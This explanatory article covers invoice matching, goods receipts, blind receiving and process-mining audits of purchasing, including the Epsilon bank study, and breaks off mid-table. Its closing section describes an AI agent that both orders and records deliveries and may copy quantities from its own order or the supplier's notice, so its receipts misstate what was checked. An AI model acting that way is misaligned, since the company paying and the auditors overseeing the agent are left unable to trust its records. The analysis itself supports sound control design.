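Changing the order is more worrying. If the supplier bills $1,100 for each laptop and the buyer then changes the order from $1,000 to $1,100, the invoice will match. Workday's software compares the invoice with the latest version of the order and runs the match again whenever somebody changes the order. Such a change is sometimes right, for instance when the buyer had typed an old price, but it means the company is comparing the invoice with a figure taken from the invoice. The price test protects the company only if someone other than the buyer has to approve the change and asks where the new price came from.

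The goods receipt can change in the same way. When an invoice is on hold because the company has no record of a delivery, Oracle's software can email the person who requested the goods and ask whether they came. One button in the email records the full order as received. A busy employee who has seen some boxes in the corridor may well press it, and the software will then release the invoice even though nobody has counted the 100 laptops. Gibby notes that a company can remove this button.

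The third way to resolve a mismatch is to override the match and pay anyway. Workday lets a company require each override to have an approval and a reason, such as "incorrect billing" or "credit memo expected". Oracle's system doesn't allow manual release of match exceptions by default, so somebody has to correct a document. However, a company must make a type of hold manually releasable before the software's routing feature can notify buyers of it.

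### When release becomes routine

Exceptions are common enough to be a large part of accounts payable work. The research firm Ardent Partners surveyed 194 leaders in accounts payable, finance or purchasing between March and May 2026. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026), the resulting report, found that on average 19.9% of invoices were exceptions. Nearly half of respondents (48%) named a high percentage of exceptions among their main challenges. Bottomline, which sells payment services, sponsored the report.

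The exception rate is higher than the rate at which three-way matches fail. Bartolini attributes the largest share of exceptions to coding errors, such as charging an invoice to the wrong account. On average, only 65.4% of invoices were linked to a purchase order, so about a third had no order to match. The previous edition, summarized in Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), reported an average exception rate of 18.4%. The change between editions is too small to call a trend in surveys of this kind.

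In the same edition, the best-performing fifth of companies had an exception rate 47% lower than the rest. Ardent Partners picked out those companies for low costs and fast processing, so their lower rate does not necessarily mean better control. Either cleaner data or looser tolerances would give them fewer exceptions.

At an exception rate of 19.9%, a company that receives 10,000 invoices a month has 1,990 exceptions, or about 95 every working day. Each may need a phone call to the supplier, the buyer or the loading dock. Most will turn out to be harmless, so a clerk who has looked into 50 late goods receipts and found nothing wrong will be inclined to release the next 50 without checking them.

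Maurizio Binatti, a consultant on SAP security, wrote in Mastering SAP that in many SAP systems the control becomes "only a mechanical procedure" of unlocking invoices without removing the cause of the block. He gives no count of such systems, so this is a practitioner's impression, but it is believable. If the clerk releases the laptop invoice this way, the company pays $100,000 for 65 laptops, the same amount it would have paid without any matching, but later.

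Binatti describes several ways to release a blocked invoice in SAP. The official way is through a screen that checks whether the user has permission to remove that type of block. But if the company has left a certain field editable, a user can also delete the block from the supplier's account, and someone in the treasury department can delete it while preparing the payment run. Neither route applies the same permission check, so a company could restrict the official screen to two supervisors and still have a dozen employees who can pay a blocked invoice.

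Settings on the order itself can have a similar effect. One requires a goods receipt before anyone can enter the invoice. Binatti found that unless the company locks this setting, an employee can switch it off after a manager has approved the order. Another marks a delivery as complete, and an employee who sets it by hand can hide the fact that the company paid for goods it never received.

He recommends making the field uneditable and letting the software release invoices only when the cause has gone. In an emergency, an employee could release one by hand using a special login that somebody else monitors. He also recommends separating the employees who unlock invoices from those who run payments. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* has a similar rule for manual work: no employee may be authorized to issue the order, match the documents and authorize payment. When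 software does the matching, the sensitive permissions are those to change an order, post a receipt, alter a tolerance or remove a block.

An auditor can test whether releasing blocked invoices has become routine. When a user manually releases a whole invoice in SAP, the system removes the payment block but keeps the blocking reasons on the individual lines. The auditor can list the invoices that were paid with a blocking reason still in place. If there are thousands and few have a note explaining the release, the company is ignoring the results of its invoice matching.

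### Which losses the match detects

Even a company that investigates every exception will miss some losses. The table covers the laptop losses listed earlier and two more that matter for matching. It assumes a 2% price tolerance, no quantity tolerance, and employees who release invoices only when they have a reason.

| Loss | Does the match detect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious supplier | Sometimes | It fails without an order or a goods receipt, but passes if an insider creates both |
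| Short delivery: 65 arrive, 100 billed | Yes | The quantity billed exceeds the quantity received |
| Overbilling: $1,100 against an agreed $1,000 | Yes | The price is above the $1,020 limit |
| Duplicate invoice | Usually | The total billed exceeds the total received, unless a genuine invoice is still to come |
| Diverted goods: 20 stolen after delivery | No | All 100 arrived, so the documents are accurate |
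| Kickback: $1,200 agreed in the order | No | The invoice agrees with the inflated order |
| Plain error | Sometimes | A wrong figure on the invoice fails, but a wrong figure on the order may pass if the supplier delivers what the order says |
| False goods receipt: 65 arrive, 100 recorded | No | The quantity billed equals the quantity recorded |
| Payment to the wrong bank account | No | None of the tests includes the account number |

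A price check on new orders is a partial remedy for the kickback scheme in the table. In Binatti's example, the company's standard price on file for an item is €10,000, but the purchase order lists €11,000. An invoice for €11,000 passes because it matches the order. An invoice for €12,000 fails, but if the supplier then gives a €1,000 credit, the software releases it at a price that is still €1,000 too high. SAP can also compare the price on a new order with the standard price and stop the order if the gap is too large. Checking before the order goes out is more useful, but it depends on somebody honest keeping the standard prices up to date. It is also little help with items the company has never bought before.

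For a false goods receipt, no change to the tolerances would help, because R in the inequalities is only the quantity that someone recorded.

### What happened at Google and Facebook

People often describe the fraud against Google and Facebook as a case of false invoices, which would make it a test of three-way matching. BTPM (2019), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported that Evaldas Rimasauskas used forged invoices and other documents to get the companies to pay "fraudulent bills".

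Prosecutors describe the fraud differently. According to the Justice Department release on Rimasauskas's sentencing, the emails diverted money that the companies owed for "legitimate goods and services". He then had forged invoices, contracts and letters submitted to banks to support the large transfers. These documents carried forged signatures of the victims' executives and false stamps with the victims' names. *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in 2017, gives the same sequence. Rimasauskas pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and the judge ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

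These documents show that the companies followed false payment instructions, and that any checks they had on a supplier's bank details did not stop the transfers. The releases don't mention purchase orders, goods receipts or matching, and they don't explain who accepted the new account details or what that person was supposed to verify. They therefore don't prove that a three-way match failed, or even that the companies ran one on these payments.

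If the prosecutors are right that the debts were genuine, even a perfect match would have approved the payments.

If instead BTPM is right that the companies paid forged invoices, a forged invoice for servers that never arrived should have failed the quantity test. But one for servers that Quanta had delivered and not yet billed could have passed every test, and Quanta's own invoice would then have been held as an apparent duplicate.

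Google told Fortune that it had detected the fraud "against our vendor management team". That fits an attack on the supplier's payment details better than one on invoice checks, although Google didn't say what the team had done. The obvious safeguard is to phone the supplier at a number already on file before paying into a new account. The Justice Department didn't say in its releases whether anyone at either company made that call.

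## The delivery record as evidence that goods arrived

If a supplier bills for 100 laptops but delivers 65, a three-way match can hold the invoice only if someone has checked how many arrived. The buyer writes the purchase order before anything ships, and the supplier can write the invoice without knowing what reached the buyer. The goods receipt is the only one of the three documents that is supposed to be written after someone looks at the delivered goods.

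### Records that agree and records that are true

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney distinguished two kinds of consistency in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Internal consistency means that a company's records agree with one another, and external consistency means that they agree with the world. If the order, receipt and invoice all list 100 laptops when only 65 arrived, the records are internally but not externally consistent.

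Their argument has five steps:

1. A company needs records that are true as well as consistent, because it pays real money on the strength of them.
2. A computer can test internal consistency with arithmetic. It usually can't test external consistency, because it can't see the goods.
3. The company therefore segregates duties, so that each record comes from a different person.
4. If the resulting records agree, the goods probably arrived, since several people would have had to conspire to produce a false set.
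5. If one person does every part, agreement proves nothing. That person can order from a fictitious supplier, record a delivery and release the payment. The books balance although nobody delivered anything, and only a look in the storeroom would reveal it.

The fourth step is the weakest because people can agree on something false without conspiring. Kayricka Wortham's subordinates at Amazon did this when they entered the fake suppliers she gave them. A receiving clerk can do the same by copying the quantity from the order onto the goods receipt instead of counting the goods. The clerk's agreement with the buyer is evidence of delivery only if the clerk did not derive the goods receipt from the order.

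*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the proceedings of an October 1987 meeting near Boston, where 38 security researchers, system designers, managers and consultants discussed the paper. One working group thought separation was weaker when two people repeated the same task, such as typing in the same data, than when they reached the same result by different processes. The group didn't settle the question and asked for more research. By its standard, a clerk's count at the loading dock is a stronger check than a second manager's signature on the order.

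Clark and Wilson's model combined separation of duties with a periodic check of the data. In comments for the workshop, they wrote that this check had to compare the data with external reality, for example by verifying the inventory. Someone had objected that they needed the check only because they didn't trust the rest of their method. They agreed this was true in practice and pointed out that companies balance their books every year despite having good controls. Another working group at the meeting added that data become more questionable the longer they go unchecked.

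ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing* estimates that about 60% of retailers' inventory records are likely to be wrong at any moment. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, 2025) found that counting the stock in a grocery business raised sales by 11%. The whole increase came from items whose records had overstated the stock, probably because the software doesn't reorder items that are recorded as being on the shelf. Theft, spoilage and mistakes at the till can also make these records wrong, so 60% is not an error rate for deliveries. But looking at the records had not revealed many of these errors.

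### Paying without an order or an invoice

One way to see what each document contributes is to take it away.

Suppose a company has no purchase orders and pays whenever the goods receipt agrees with the invoice. A supplier could send 100 laptops that nobody wanted, bill $1,500 for each and get paid, because the clerk did count 100. The Journal of Accountancy describes a common fraud like this, in which a vendor ships a business goods it never ordered, at inflated prices, and the owner assumes she must have ordered them. Without a purchase order, the company has no record that anyone authorized the purchase or agreed to the price.

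The invoice is easier to do without. The best-known example is Ford. In *Reengineering Work*, published in the Harvard Business Review, the consultant Michael Hammer (1990) wrote that Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America in the early 1980s and hoped to cut about 20% of them with new computer systems. Its managers then learned that Mazda had five people doing this work. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

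Ford's clerks had been matching 14 items of data across the order, receipt and invoice, and spent most of their time on mismatches. Under the new process, buyers entered each order in a shared database. When goods arrived, a receiving clerk checked the database for a matching outstanding order. If there was one, the clerk accepted the goods and entered the receipt, and the computer prepared a check. Otherwise, the clerk sent the goods back. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices, and its rule became "We pay when we receive the goods." Ford cut staff by 75% where it introduced the process.

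Only the part number, unit of measure and supplier code still had to match. Because quantity did not, Ford presumably paid the order price for whatever quantity the clerk entered.

Hammer's account is good evidence that a company can pay its suppliers without invoices, but weak evidence about how well this controls payments. He sold this kind of redesign, and strategy+business reports that such anecdotes were the foundation of the consulting practice he helped build. He gives no figures for how often Ford paid for parts that never arrived, before or after the change. His claim that discrepancies between the financial and physical records disappeared could be true only if the receiving clerks made no mistakes.

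Companies can now buy this process as a standard feature of their ERP software. SAP's *Performing Receipt Settlements* explains evaluated receipt settlement, in which the supplier agrees not to send an invoice. The buyer's software creates one from the order and the goods receipt, and sends the supplier a record of what it has settled. SAP lists the absence of price and quantity variances as an advantage. These variances can't occur because the software calculates the invoice from the same two records that a supplier's invoice would be checked against.

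The table shows what a company would pay for the laptops under each method, assuming a price of $1,000 and no quantity tolerance.

| Laptops that arrive | Clerk records | Supplier bills, or would bill | Three-way match pays | Payment on receipt pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 100 | Nothing until someone resolves the exception | $65,000 |
| 65 | 100 | 65 | $65,000 | $100,000 |
| 65 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
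| 100 | 65 | 100 | Nothing until someone resolves the exception | $65,000 |

Payment on receipt does better in the first row, because the supplier immediately gets what it has earned and no clerk has to investigate. It does worse in the second row, where an honest supplier's invoice would have protected the company from its clerk's mistake. Without the invoice, the company overpays by $35,000. In the fourth row, the supplier is underpaid by $35,000 and will surely complain. Since suppliers have more reason to report underpayments than overpayments, the uncorrected mistakes will mostly be in their favor.

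SAP's *Using Evaluated Invoice Settlement* tells companies to use the method only if their agreements with the supplier are clear, the prices on their orders are up to date, and they record goods movements promptly and accurately. Mobil's Australian company adopted a similar approach well after installing SAP's software and largely eliminated invoices, according to *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle*.

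### Paying without a receipt

A company that drops the goods receipt has only a two-way match, which gives the same result whether 100 laptops arrive, 65 arrive or none do. The match can still catch a price that is too high or a bill for more than the company ordered.

Some purchases don't justify a receipt. The New York State Comptroller's *Section Overview and Policies*, a guide for state agencies, exempts utilities, courier services, postage refills and legal settlements, among others. Ohio's accounting system doesn't allow a receipt for anything bought with a payment card, according to the state's *Creating a Receipt by Quantity*. Without a receipt, the company relies on the person expecting a purchase to complain if it doesn't arrive. That works fairly well if 35 of 100 laptops are missing, since 35 employees will still be without one, but badly for a box of spare cables. Any complaint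 may also come after the company has paid.

When a company requires a receipt, posting it can be enough to release the money, because the software can then lift the payment block automatically. SAP recommends running the job that lifts these blocks every two to four hours. The person who posts the receipt may therefore be the last to exercise any judgment before the company pays.

### Blind receiving

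The person who confirms a delivery should rely on a count of the goods. The Arizona General Accounting Office's *Receiving* (2015) tells state agencies to inspect goods and to count, weigh or measure them before completing the receiving report. But a clerk who has the purchase order can copy its quantities into the report without counting anything.

Blind receiving prevents the receiver from copying the quantities ordered instead of counting the goods. The receiver gets a copy of the order without the quantities, counts what arrived and enters the number. New York's comptroller requires state agencies to do this whenever possible. *Evidence of receipt of goods*, a regulation in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires an agency that uses a copy of the purchase order as its receiving report to omit the quantities ordered. The comptroller also warns that when a purchase is made without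 an order, staff often send the receiver the invoice and ask whether everything on it arrived, which lets the receiver see the quantities and confirm them without counting.

Software can make it easier either to enter the quantities received or to accept the quantities on the order. Premier's *Handling Receipts* (2022), an ERP system's help page, describes two versions of the receiving screen. Users set up for blind receiving see zeros and have to replace them with the quantities received. Other users see a prompt to receive everything on the order, and clicking "Yes" fills in all the quantities still due.

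Companies known for accurate inventories also count their existing stock blind. *Best Practices in Achieving Consistent, Accurate Physical Counts of Inventory* (GAO, 2002) examines seven of them, including Boeing, FedEx and 3M, and lists blind counts among 12 key factors they had in common. But GAO chose companies that were already good at counting, so the study can't show how much of their accuracy came from counting blind.

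The most useful measurements of how an expected answer affects a check come from hospitals. Drukker, Droste and colleagues (2020), in *Expected‐value bias in routine third‐trimester growth scans*, recorded 16 ultrasound operators making 1,409 measurements of fetuses and tracked where they looked. As an operator adjusts the markers on the image, the machine displays the usual age of a fetus that size. The operators usually knew the true age from an earlier scan. They looked at the display before saving 91.4% of the measurements. They adjusted 47.7% of measurements toward the expected age and 19.7% away from it.

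Some of those adjustments were probably correct. Most fetuses are close to the expected size, so fixing a badly placed marker will often bring the measurement closer to the expected value. The repeat measurements are more relevant to a loading dock. Drukker and colleagues found that operators were more likely to measure again when the first result was far from what they expected. Head measurements that operators repeated were off by 15.1 days on average, compared with 10.2 days for those they accepted.

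A receiving clerk who recounts only when the result differs from the order is more likely to miss a real shortage. Suppose 98 laptops arrive against an order for 100, and each count has a 5% chance of coming out at 100 by mistake. A clerk who counts once, without knowing the order, will record 100 in 5% of such cases. A clerk who knows the order and counts up to three times, stopping as soon as the result is 100, will record 100 in about 14% (1 − 0.95³). However, the clerk who counts only once will report more false shortages when all 100 laptops have arrived, because nothing prompts a second count.

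*Evaluation of a Novel System for RFID Intraoperative Cardiovascular Analytics* (Hendricks, Mecca and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly the same test with surgical instruments. Four teams of nurses and technologists counted a set of 98 instruments using a sheet that wrongly listed 100. Various team members noticed the error and corrected the sheet, but a few missed it at first. The study was small, and its main purpose was to test a tracking system whose manufacturer took part. It shows that people given the wrong number can miss a shortage of two, but because no team counted without a sheet, it doesn't show how many more people would have noticed the shortage in a blind count.

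Research on medication is less encouraging about checks in which one person prompts another. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

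These studies all suggest that a clerk who knows the expected quantity will miss some shortages that a clerk counting without it would catch, although none of them took place at a loading dock, and counting laptops is easier than measuring a fetus. The larger benefit of withholding the quantity is probably that the clerk has to count the goods and can't just copy the number from the order.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, blind receiving takes a long time. It suggests a quicker version in which the business withholds the expected quantities only for randomly chosen deliveries and expensive goods. If a supplier sends 10 short deliveries in a year and the company counts a random tenth of all deliveries, it has about a 65% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That may be enough to expose a supplier that cheats regularly, but most individual shortages will go undetected.

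A clerk who counts a delivery without seeing the ordered quantity can't tell the driver that 35 laptops are missing. The software could show the ordered quantity after the clerk has entered a count, and require a second person to recount if the two differ. The supplier's packing slip normally lists the quantities, so the clerk can easily see them anyway. The Journal of Accountancy suggests asking suppliers to leave them out.

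### Services, licenses and goods the buyer never sees

Counting works for laptops on a dock. For other purchases, the company has to ask who observed what.

With services, the person who did the work is often the only one who saw it. New York's comptroller accepts timesheets, sign-in sheets and cleaning logs as supporting documents. When an office cleaner works alone at night, the log they fill in is the supplier's claim, much like an invoice. Office staff can see whether the floors are clean, but not whether the cleaner stayed for two hours or four. A company that pays by the hour therefore needs someone to observe the hours worked. For installation work, the comptroller tells agencies to visit the site and verify that the vendor is working when it claims to be. The comptroller also wants receivers to record ongoing services, such as temporary staffing, without knowing the quantity ordered.

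Receipt of professional advice is harder still to verify. The comptroller lets agencies record a dollar amount instead of a quantity where it isn't feasible to order and bill by increments of time. An employee who has read a consultant's report can confirm that it exists and judge its quality, but can't tell from the report whether it took 300 hours. If the employee enters $60,000 as "received" because the invoice is for $60,000, the entry adds nothing to the match. SAP's receipt settlement can also pay for services from a service entry sheet, but if someone fills in that sheet from the contractor's own timesheet, the contractor has in effect written the invoice.

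A company pays for insurance, warranties and memberships before it can observe much of what it bought. It can confirm that it holds an insurance policy, but it won't learn whether the insurer pays claims until it files one.

A company that buys 100 software licenses may get an email and a web page that lists 100 permitted users, but the supplier controls both. An administrator can test the licenses by assigning them to employees, but if only 65 employees need the software this year, nobody will test the other 35. Clark and Wilson acknowledged a related limit in their workshop comments. They thought their model might work well only where data can be checked against some external reality, and gave election forecasts as an example of data that can't be checked until the votes are in. A company can check a license by seeing whether the software runs, but it has to use the license to do so.

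When a supplier ships goods directly to a buyer's customer, the buyer never sees them. Suppose a reseller asks its supplier to send 100 laptops straight to a customer. The supplier knows what it packed, the carrier knows how many boxes it handed over, and the customer can find out what was in them. Any goods receipt the reseller posts only repeats what one of them reported. The customer is the best source of evidence about a shortage if it has to pay, because it will object to a bill for 100 laptops if it received 65. It is a poor source if the laptops are free replacements and it doesn't know how many to expect. The reseller could wait for the customer's confirmation before paying, but the supplier's payment would then depend on a company it has no contract with.

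Sometimes the buyer's staff see the goods but keep the record in the supplier's software. New York lets agencies do this for some purchases whose prices change often, such as prescription drugs and perishable food, where the vendor's system tracks deliveries against orders. Even if a kitchen worker counts every case of lettuce, the count is stored in a system run by the company that sends the bill. An agency that kept its own copy could at least show whether the figure had changed.

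The weakest receipt is one that software posts from the supplier's shipping notice, an electronic message listing what the supplier says it has sent. At most, someone in the supplier's warehouse saw the goods. If the order, the notice and the invoice all list 100 laptops, the invoice will pass a three-way match even if only 65 arrived, because the company has compared its order with two statements from the supplier. Under evaluated receipt settlement, the notice would also determine how much the company pays.

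CTAS's *The Receiving Report*, written for county governments in Tennessee, notes that some organizations save time by using the packing slip as the receipt. This is sound if a clerk checks each line against the contents of the boxes before signing. If the clerk signs without opening them, the buyer's record only repeats the supplier's figure. The same is true if a scheduled job or an AI agent copies the figure from a message.

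A company might still rely on the packing list from a supplier it has dealt with for years, since a careful supplier's list may well be more accurate than a rushed clerk's count. The company has to count some of the deliveries itself to know whether the list is accurate.

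## How far companies follow these controls

Auditors test whether a control's design would prevent or detect an error if employees carried it out properly, and whether employees do carry it out. They test both because a company can ignore a sensible rule or follow a poor one. Werner et al. place the test of design early in an audit, straight after auditors collect information.

Suppose a company pays for laptops only after a receiving clerk has counted them. The design is sound, but the control isn't working if the clerk copies the number from the packing slip instead of counting. If the company lets the buyer record the delivery, the design is flawed even if everyone follows it.

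### Reconstructing purchases from event logs

ERP systems keep event logs, which list who did what to each order or invoice, and when. Process mining uses software to reconstruct each purchase's path from these logs.

*Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, gives an example in which Mike enters a $100 invoice on February 12 but dates it February 10. Twenty minutes later John raises the amount to $120, and a minute after that he signs the invoice. The finished invoice would show $120, the February 10 date and John's signature. The log also shows the original amount, the real date of entry and that John changed the invoice before approving it.

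### Purchasing at a European financial company

Jans's *Internal Fraud Risk Reduction by Data Mining and Process Mining* studied a financial company, given the pseudonym Epsilon, that bought about €1.4 billion of goods and services a year and handled about 170,000 incoming invoices. The company's investigations department suggested studying purchasing because no fraud case had ever arisen there, which the investigators took as a sign that fraud was going undetected. This is weak evidence, since a process with no fraud would also produce no cases.

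About 140 purchasing cells placed Epsilon's orders. An employee called the subject expert asked a cell to buy something, and the cell entered the order in SAP. Usually two people then approved it, one after the other. When the goods arrived, the subject expert signed a paper form and returned it to the cell, which entered the goods receipt. A separate department entered the invoice, and the software compared it with the receipt. If they didn't match, the problem went back to the purchasing cell, which could change the order, request a credit note or enter another goods receipt.

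This design has a weakness, because the same cell places orders and records deliveries. The safeguard is the subject expert's signature, but it is on paper. As Jans describes the process, the software does not seem to stop a cell from entering a receipt without a signed form, even when an invoice is blocked for lack of a receipt.

Epsilon paid for at least half of the order lines in one sample without recording a delivery. In *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, Jans, Lybaert and colleagues studied 10,000 order lines, drawn at random from 402,108 in Belgium, all from orders that led to an invoice in 2007. The most common sequence of steps, followed by 3,066 lines, went from order and approval to invoice and payment with no goods receipt. Four of the next seven most common sequences also had no receipt. Together, these five sequences cover 5,113 lines.

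This was apparently within the rules, since the company's own experts told Jans and colleagues that the common paths followed its procedures. Each order line had a setting that required a goods receipt before payment, and employees could switch it off. When it was on, the software enforced it with only one exception in the 10,000 lines. An auditor who tested only whether the control worked when switched on would pass it, even though employees could decide whether it applied. Epsilon's purchases included catering, training and advertising, which can't be counted on delivery the way goods can, so some of these lines probably needed no receipt.

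Jans also examined all 26,185 lines from the same company's orders created in January 2007, and a much smaller share of them lacked a goods receipt. The most common path included a receipt, and the path that made up 31% of the sample accounted for less than 1% of these lines. Other common paths without a receipt covered about 14%. Jans doesn't explain the difference, so the figure of one half is a poor guide to Epsilon's purchasing as a whole, let alone to other companies.

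### Which rules employees broke

Jans checked both sets of order lines against Epsilon's rules. In the table, the final approval is the one that allows an order to go to the supplier.

| Rule | Breaches in the sample of 10,000 lines | Breaches in 26,185 lines from January |
|---|---|---|
| Different people give the first and final approval | 0 | 0 |
| Different people record the receipt and the invoice | 0 | 0 |
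| Different people give the final approval and record the receipt | 21 (0.2%) | 175 (0.7%) |
| Only certain orders may skip the first approval | 259 (2.6%) | 742 (2.8%) |
| Changes above a set size need new approval | 77 (0.8%) | 448 (1.7%) |
| Every order has at least one approval | 1 | 2 in Jans's text, 3 in the summary table |
| No payment without a receipt where one is compulsory | 1 | 3 |

The first row is an example of dynamic separation. One employee gave 1,512 first approvals and 1,733 final ones in the sample, but never both for the same version of an order.

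Some Epsilon employees broke the rule that the final approver may not record the receipt. According to Jans and colleagues, the company had not set its software to enforce this rule. Four people were responsible for the 21 breaches in the sample, and two of them for 19. In January, one person was responsible for 129 of the 175 breaches. The rule applies only to lines with a receipt, and the breach rate among those was roughly 0.4% in the sample and 0.8% in January, or a little higher. That is low for a rule that the software didn't enforce. Most approvers may have been conscientious, but it is at least as likely that they rarely had reason to enter a receipt, since that was the purchasing cells' job.

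None of these checks tested whether the person who placed an order also recorded its delivery. This is the combination of duties that matters most for an AI agent doing both jobs, and Epsilon's procedures allowed it within a cell. A low breach rate in the table therefore doesn't mean someone independent of the buyer recorded each delivery.

The rule on changes let an employee change an order of up to about €12,500 by 5% without new approval, and one between €12,500 and €125,000 by 2%. On a €100,000 order for laptops, a buyer could add €2,000 after the last approval and share the money with the supplier. Jans and colleagues describe this kind of scheme and point out that auditors could find it by looking for an employee who repeatedly changes one supplier's orders. A check for breaches would miss it because every change is within the limit.

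Some apparent breaches had innocent explanations. In the January data, Jans first found 265 payments with no invoice, 216 of them by one employee. A manual review showed that all 265 were based on a subsequent debit, a type of document that Jans had left out of the log. The check for skipped first approvals initially flagged 938 breaches in the sample, but the process-mining software had mishandled decimal amounts, and converting them to cents reduced the number to 259. Jans thought that some of those might be legitimate exceptions that nobody had mentioned, so the 2.6% breach rate could be too high.

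### What internal auditors missed

*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) analyzed purchasing data from a leading global bank. It found payments without approval and breaches of segregation of duties that the bank's internal auditors had missed when they examined the same data. *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012) and *Does Process Mining Add to Internal Auditing?* (Jans, Depaire and Vanhoof, 2011) reached similar conclusions about a large financial institution. These institutions are anonymous and may all be the same company, so the three papers can't be counted as independent confirmations.

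Auditors probably miss such breaches partly because they test only a sample of cases. In Fluxicon's *The Benefits of Process Mining in Auditing*, Erik Davelaar, an IT auditor at KPMG, contrasts a sample of 25 cases with an analysis of all the cases in a year. If 0.21% of order lines break a rule, as in the Epsilon sample, a random sample of 25 lines has about a 5% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9979²⁵). At January's rate, the chance is about 15%. An auditor could therefore carry out the test correctly, find no breaches and report that the control worked.

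In *Process Mining of event logs*, Chiu and Jans (2019) examined the complete log of a large European bank and again found employees who broke segregation rules. They also looked for people involved in several kinds of violation, which makes sense given how few employees were behind the breaches at Epsilon.

### Other organizations

Auditors at the City of Vienna found that people mostly followed the approval rule for large orders but often didn't follow the required sequence of documents. Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, describe an audit of one organization's purchasing in 2019, covering all 2,550 cases. Two people had to release any order above €20,000. The auditors found one exception, where one of the two people who released the order lacked the authority to approve that amount.

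In about 7% of cases, someone recorded the invoice before anyone placed the order. Handler and Preslmayr took this as a sign that employees were buying things without authorization. Recording the invoice first also makes matching almost useless, since an employee can copy the order from the invoice.

The Vienna auditors couldn't tell whether staff had checked every invoice before payment, because staff hadn't consistently recorded the checks. Two people had to release any invoice that differed from the order by more than 10% or €1,000, but in individual cases this didn't happen. The 17% of invoiced orders that had no release were all for office supplies, which didn't require one.

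Manufacturers may rely on delivery records much more than banks do. The BPI Challenge 2019, a competition for process-mining analysts, used the purchasing log of a large paint and coatings company based in the Netherlands. Of its 251,734 order lines, 236,192 (94%) required a three-way match and only 1,044 (0.4%) a two-way match. The remaining 14,498 were for consignment goods, which the company invoiced through a separate process. For most three-way lines, the invoice could arrive before the goods, but the software was supposed to block payment until someone recorded the delivery. Later changes to quantities and approvals caused significant delays and extra manual work. The difference from Epsilon is unsurprising because a paint company mostly buys physical goods. The categories describe how the control was designed, so they don't show whether anyone counted the goods.

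Disclosures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offer a broader but cruder measure. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005), Weili Ge and Sarah McVay studied 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses soon after the Act. Lack of segregation of duties was among the common problems. Companies that disclosed a weakness tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others, and the weaknesses usually arose because the companies had put too few resources into accounting controls. These findings are consistent with the difficulty a small company has in dividing one bookkeeper's work among four people.

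Large companies can have segregation failures that never appear in these disclosures, because few purchasing failures at a company the size of Epsilon would be big enough to count as material.

### Who typed the receipt and who saw the goods

An event log is good evidence of which login entered a record and when, but weaker evidence of who was at the keyboard. Jans and colleagues note that employees, once logged in, typically don't have to identify themselves again for each entry, so a coworker could make entries on an unattended computer. Companies can also switch off parts of the log to save computing capacity.

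Even an accurate timestamp may not show when the work happened. Fluxicon's *A Process Mining Data Quality Study at the Swiss National Bank* (2021) explains that the bank's payment log recorded when someone saved a field on the screen, which could differ from when an employee did the task. For example, a goods receipt saved on Friday might record a delivery from Tuesday.

Employees can breach procedure without committing fraud. In a separate analysis, Jans used statistical clustering to pick out a small group of Epsilon's orders with unusual patterns of changes. The company's experts examined them and found nine cases of circumvented procedure, one mistake that nobody had noticed and no fraud. Employees who collude can also commit fraud while following every procedure. Jans considered this kind of fraud extremely difficult to detect from logs, except perhaps when two people work together more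 closely than their jobs require.

Epsilon's log shows who typed in each delivery receipt, but the signature of the subject expert who was supposed to have seen the goods is on a paper form. If a final approver typed in a receipt from a form that the expert had honestly signed, the log would show a breach even though someone else had confirmed the delivery. If a buyer typed in a receipt without a form, the order could pass every check in the table.

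## When one AI agent places orders and confirms delivery

An AI agent that may both place orders and record deliveries has the same conflict of duties as Epsilon's purchasing cells, possibly without even the paper form. The argument against giving an agent both permissions runs as follows:

1. A three-way match tests whether goods arrived only if the goods receipt is an independent record, so its maker must not derive it from the order or from the supplier's own figures.
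2. An agent that places orders and posts receipts may derive a receipt from its own order, or from a message the supplier sent.
3. Nobody else looks at the goods before the company pays.
4. A successful match is therefore no evidence that the goods arrived.

This conclusion holds only if the agent always copies its receipts from the order. If it does so only sometimes, the match is weaker but still catches some shortages. Suppose a company receives 10,000 deliveries, of which 200 are short, and the suppliers bill for the full amount each time. A dock clerk whose counts catch 95% of shortages lets 10 through, about 0.1% of the invoices that pass. An agent that always copies the order lets all 200 through, or 2%, the same rate as with no matching. If the agent copies the order 30% of the time and uses a real count otherwise, about 67 get through, or 0.7%. The company also can't tell from the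 match which invoices were checked against a real count.

The argument would apply equally to a person, or to a scheduled job that copies the supplier's shipping notice. But a language model can fill gaps that would stop older software. If a carrier's email says "delivered" and gives no quantity, a script that needs a quantity will normally stop with an error. A language model can use the quantity from the order instead, which is a very plausible guess.

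An agent that only posted receipts could make the same guess, since it could look up the order. Giving one agent both jobs adds another risk. If the department asked for 10 laptops and the agent ordered 100, the agent will also expect 100, so a delivery of 100 will look correct to it.

### One delivery, recorded three ways

Suppose an agent orders 100 laptops, the supplier ships 65 and bills for $100,000, and the company pays only after a three-way match. Whether the match reveals the shortfall depends on how the quantity gets into the goods receipt.

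| Source of the quantity | Quantity recorded | Result of the match | Company pays | Can the agent change the quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
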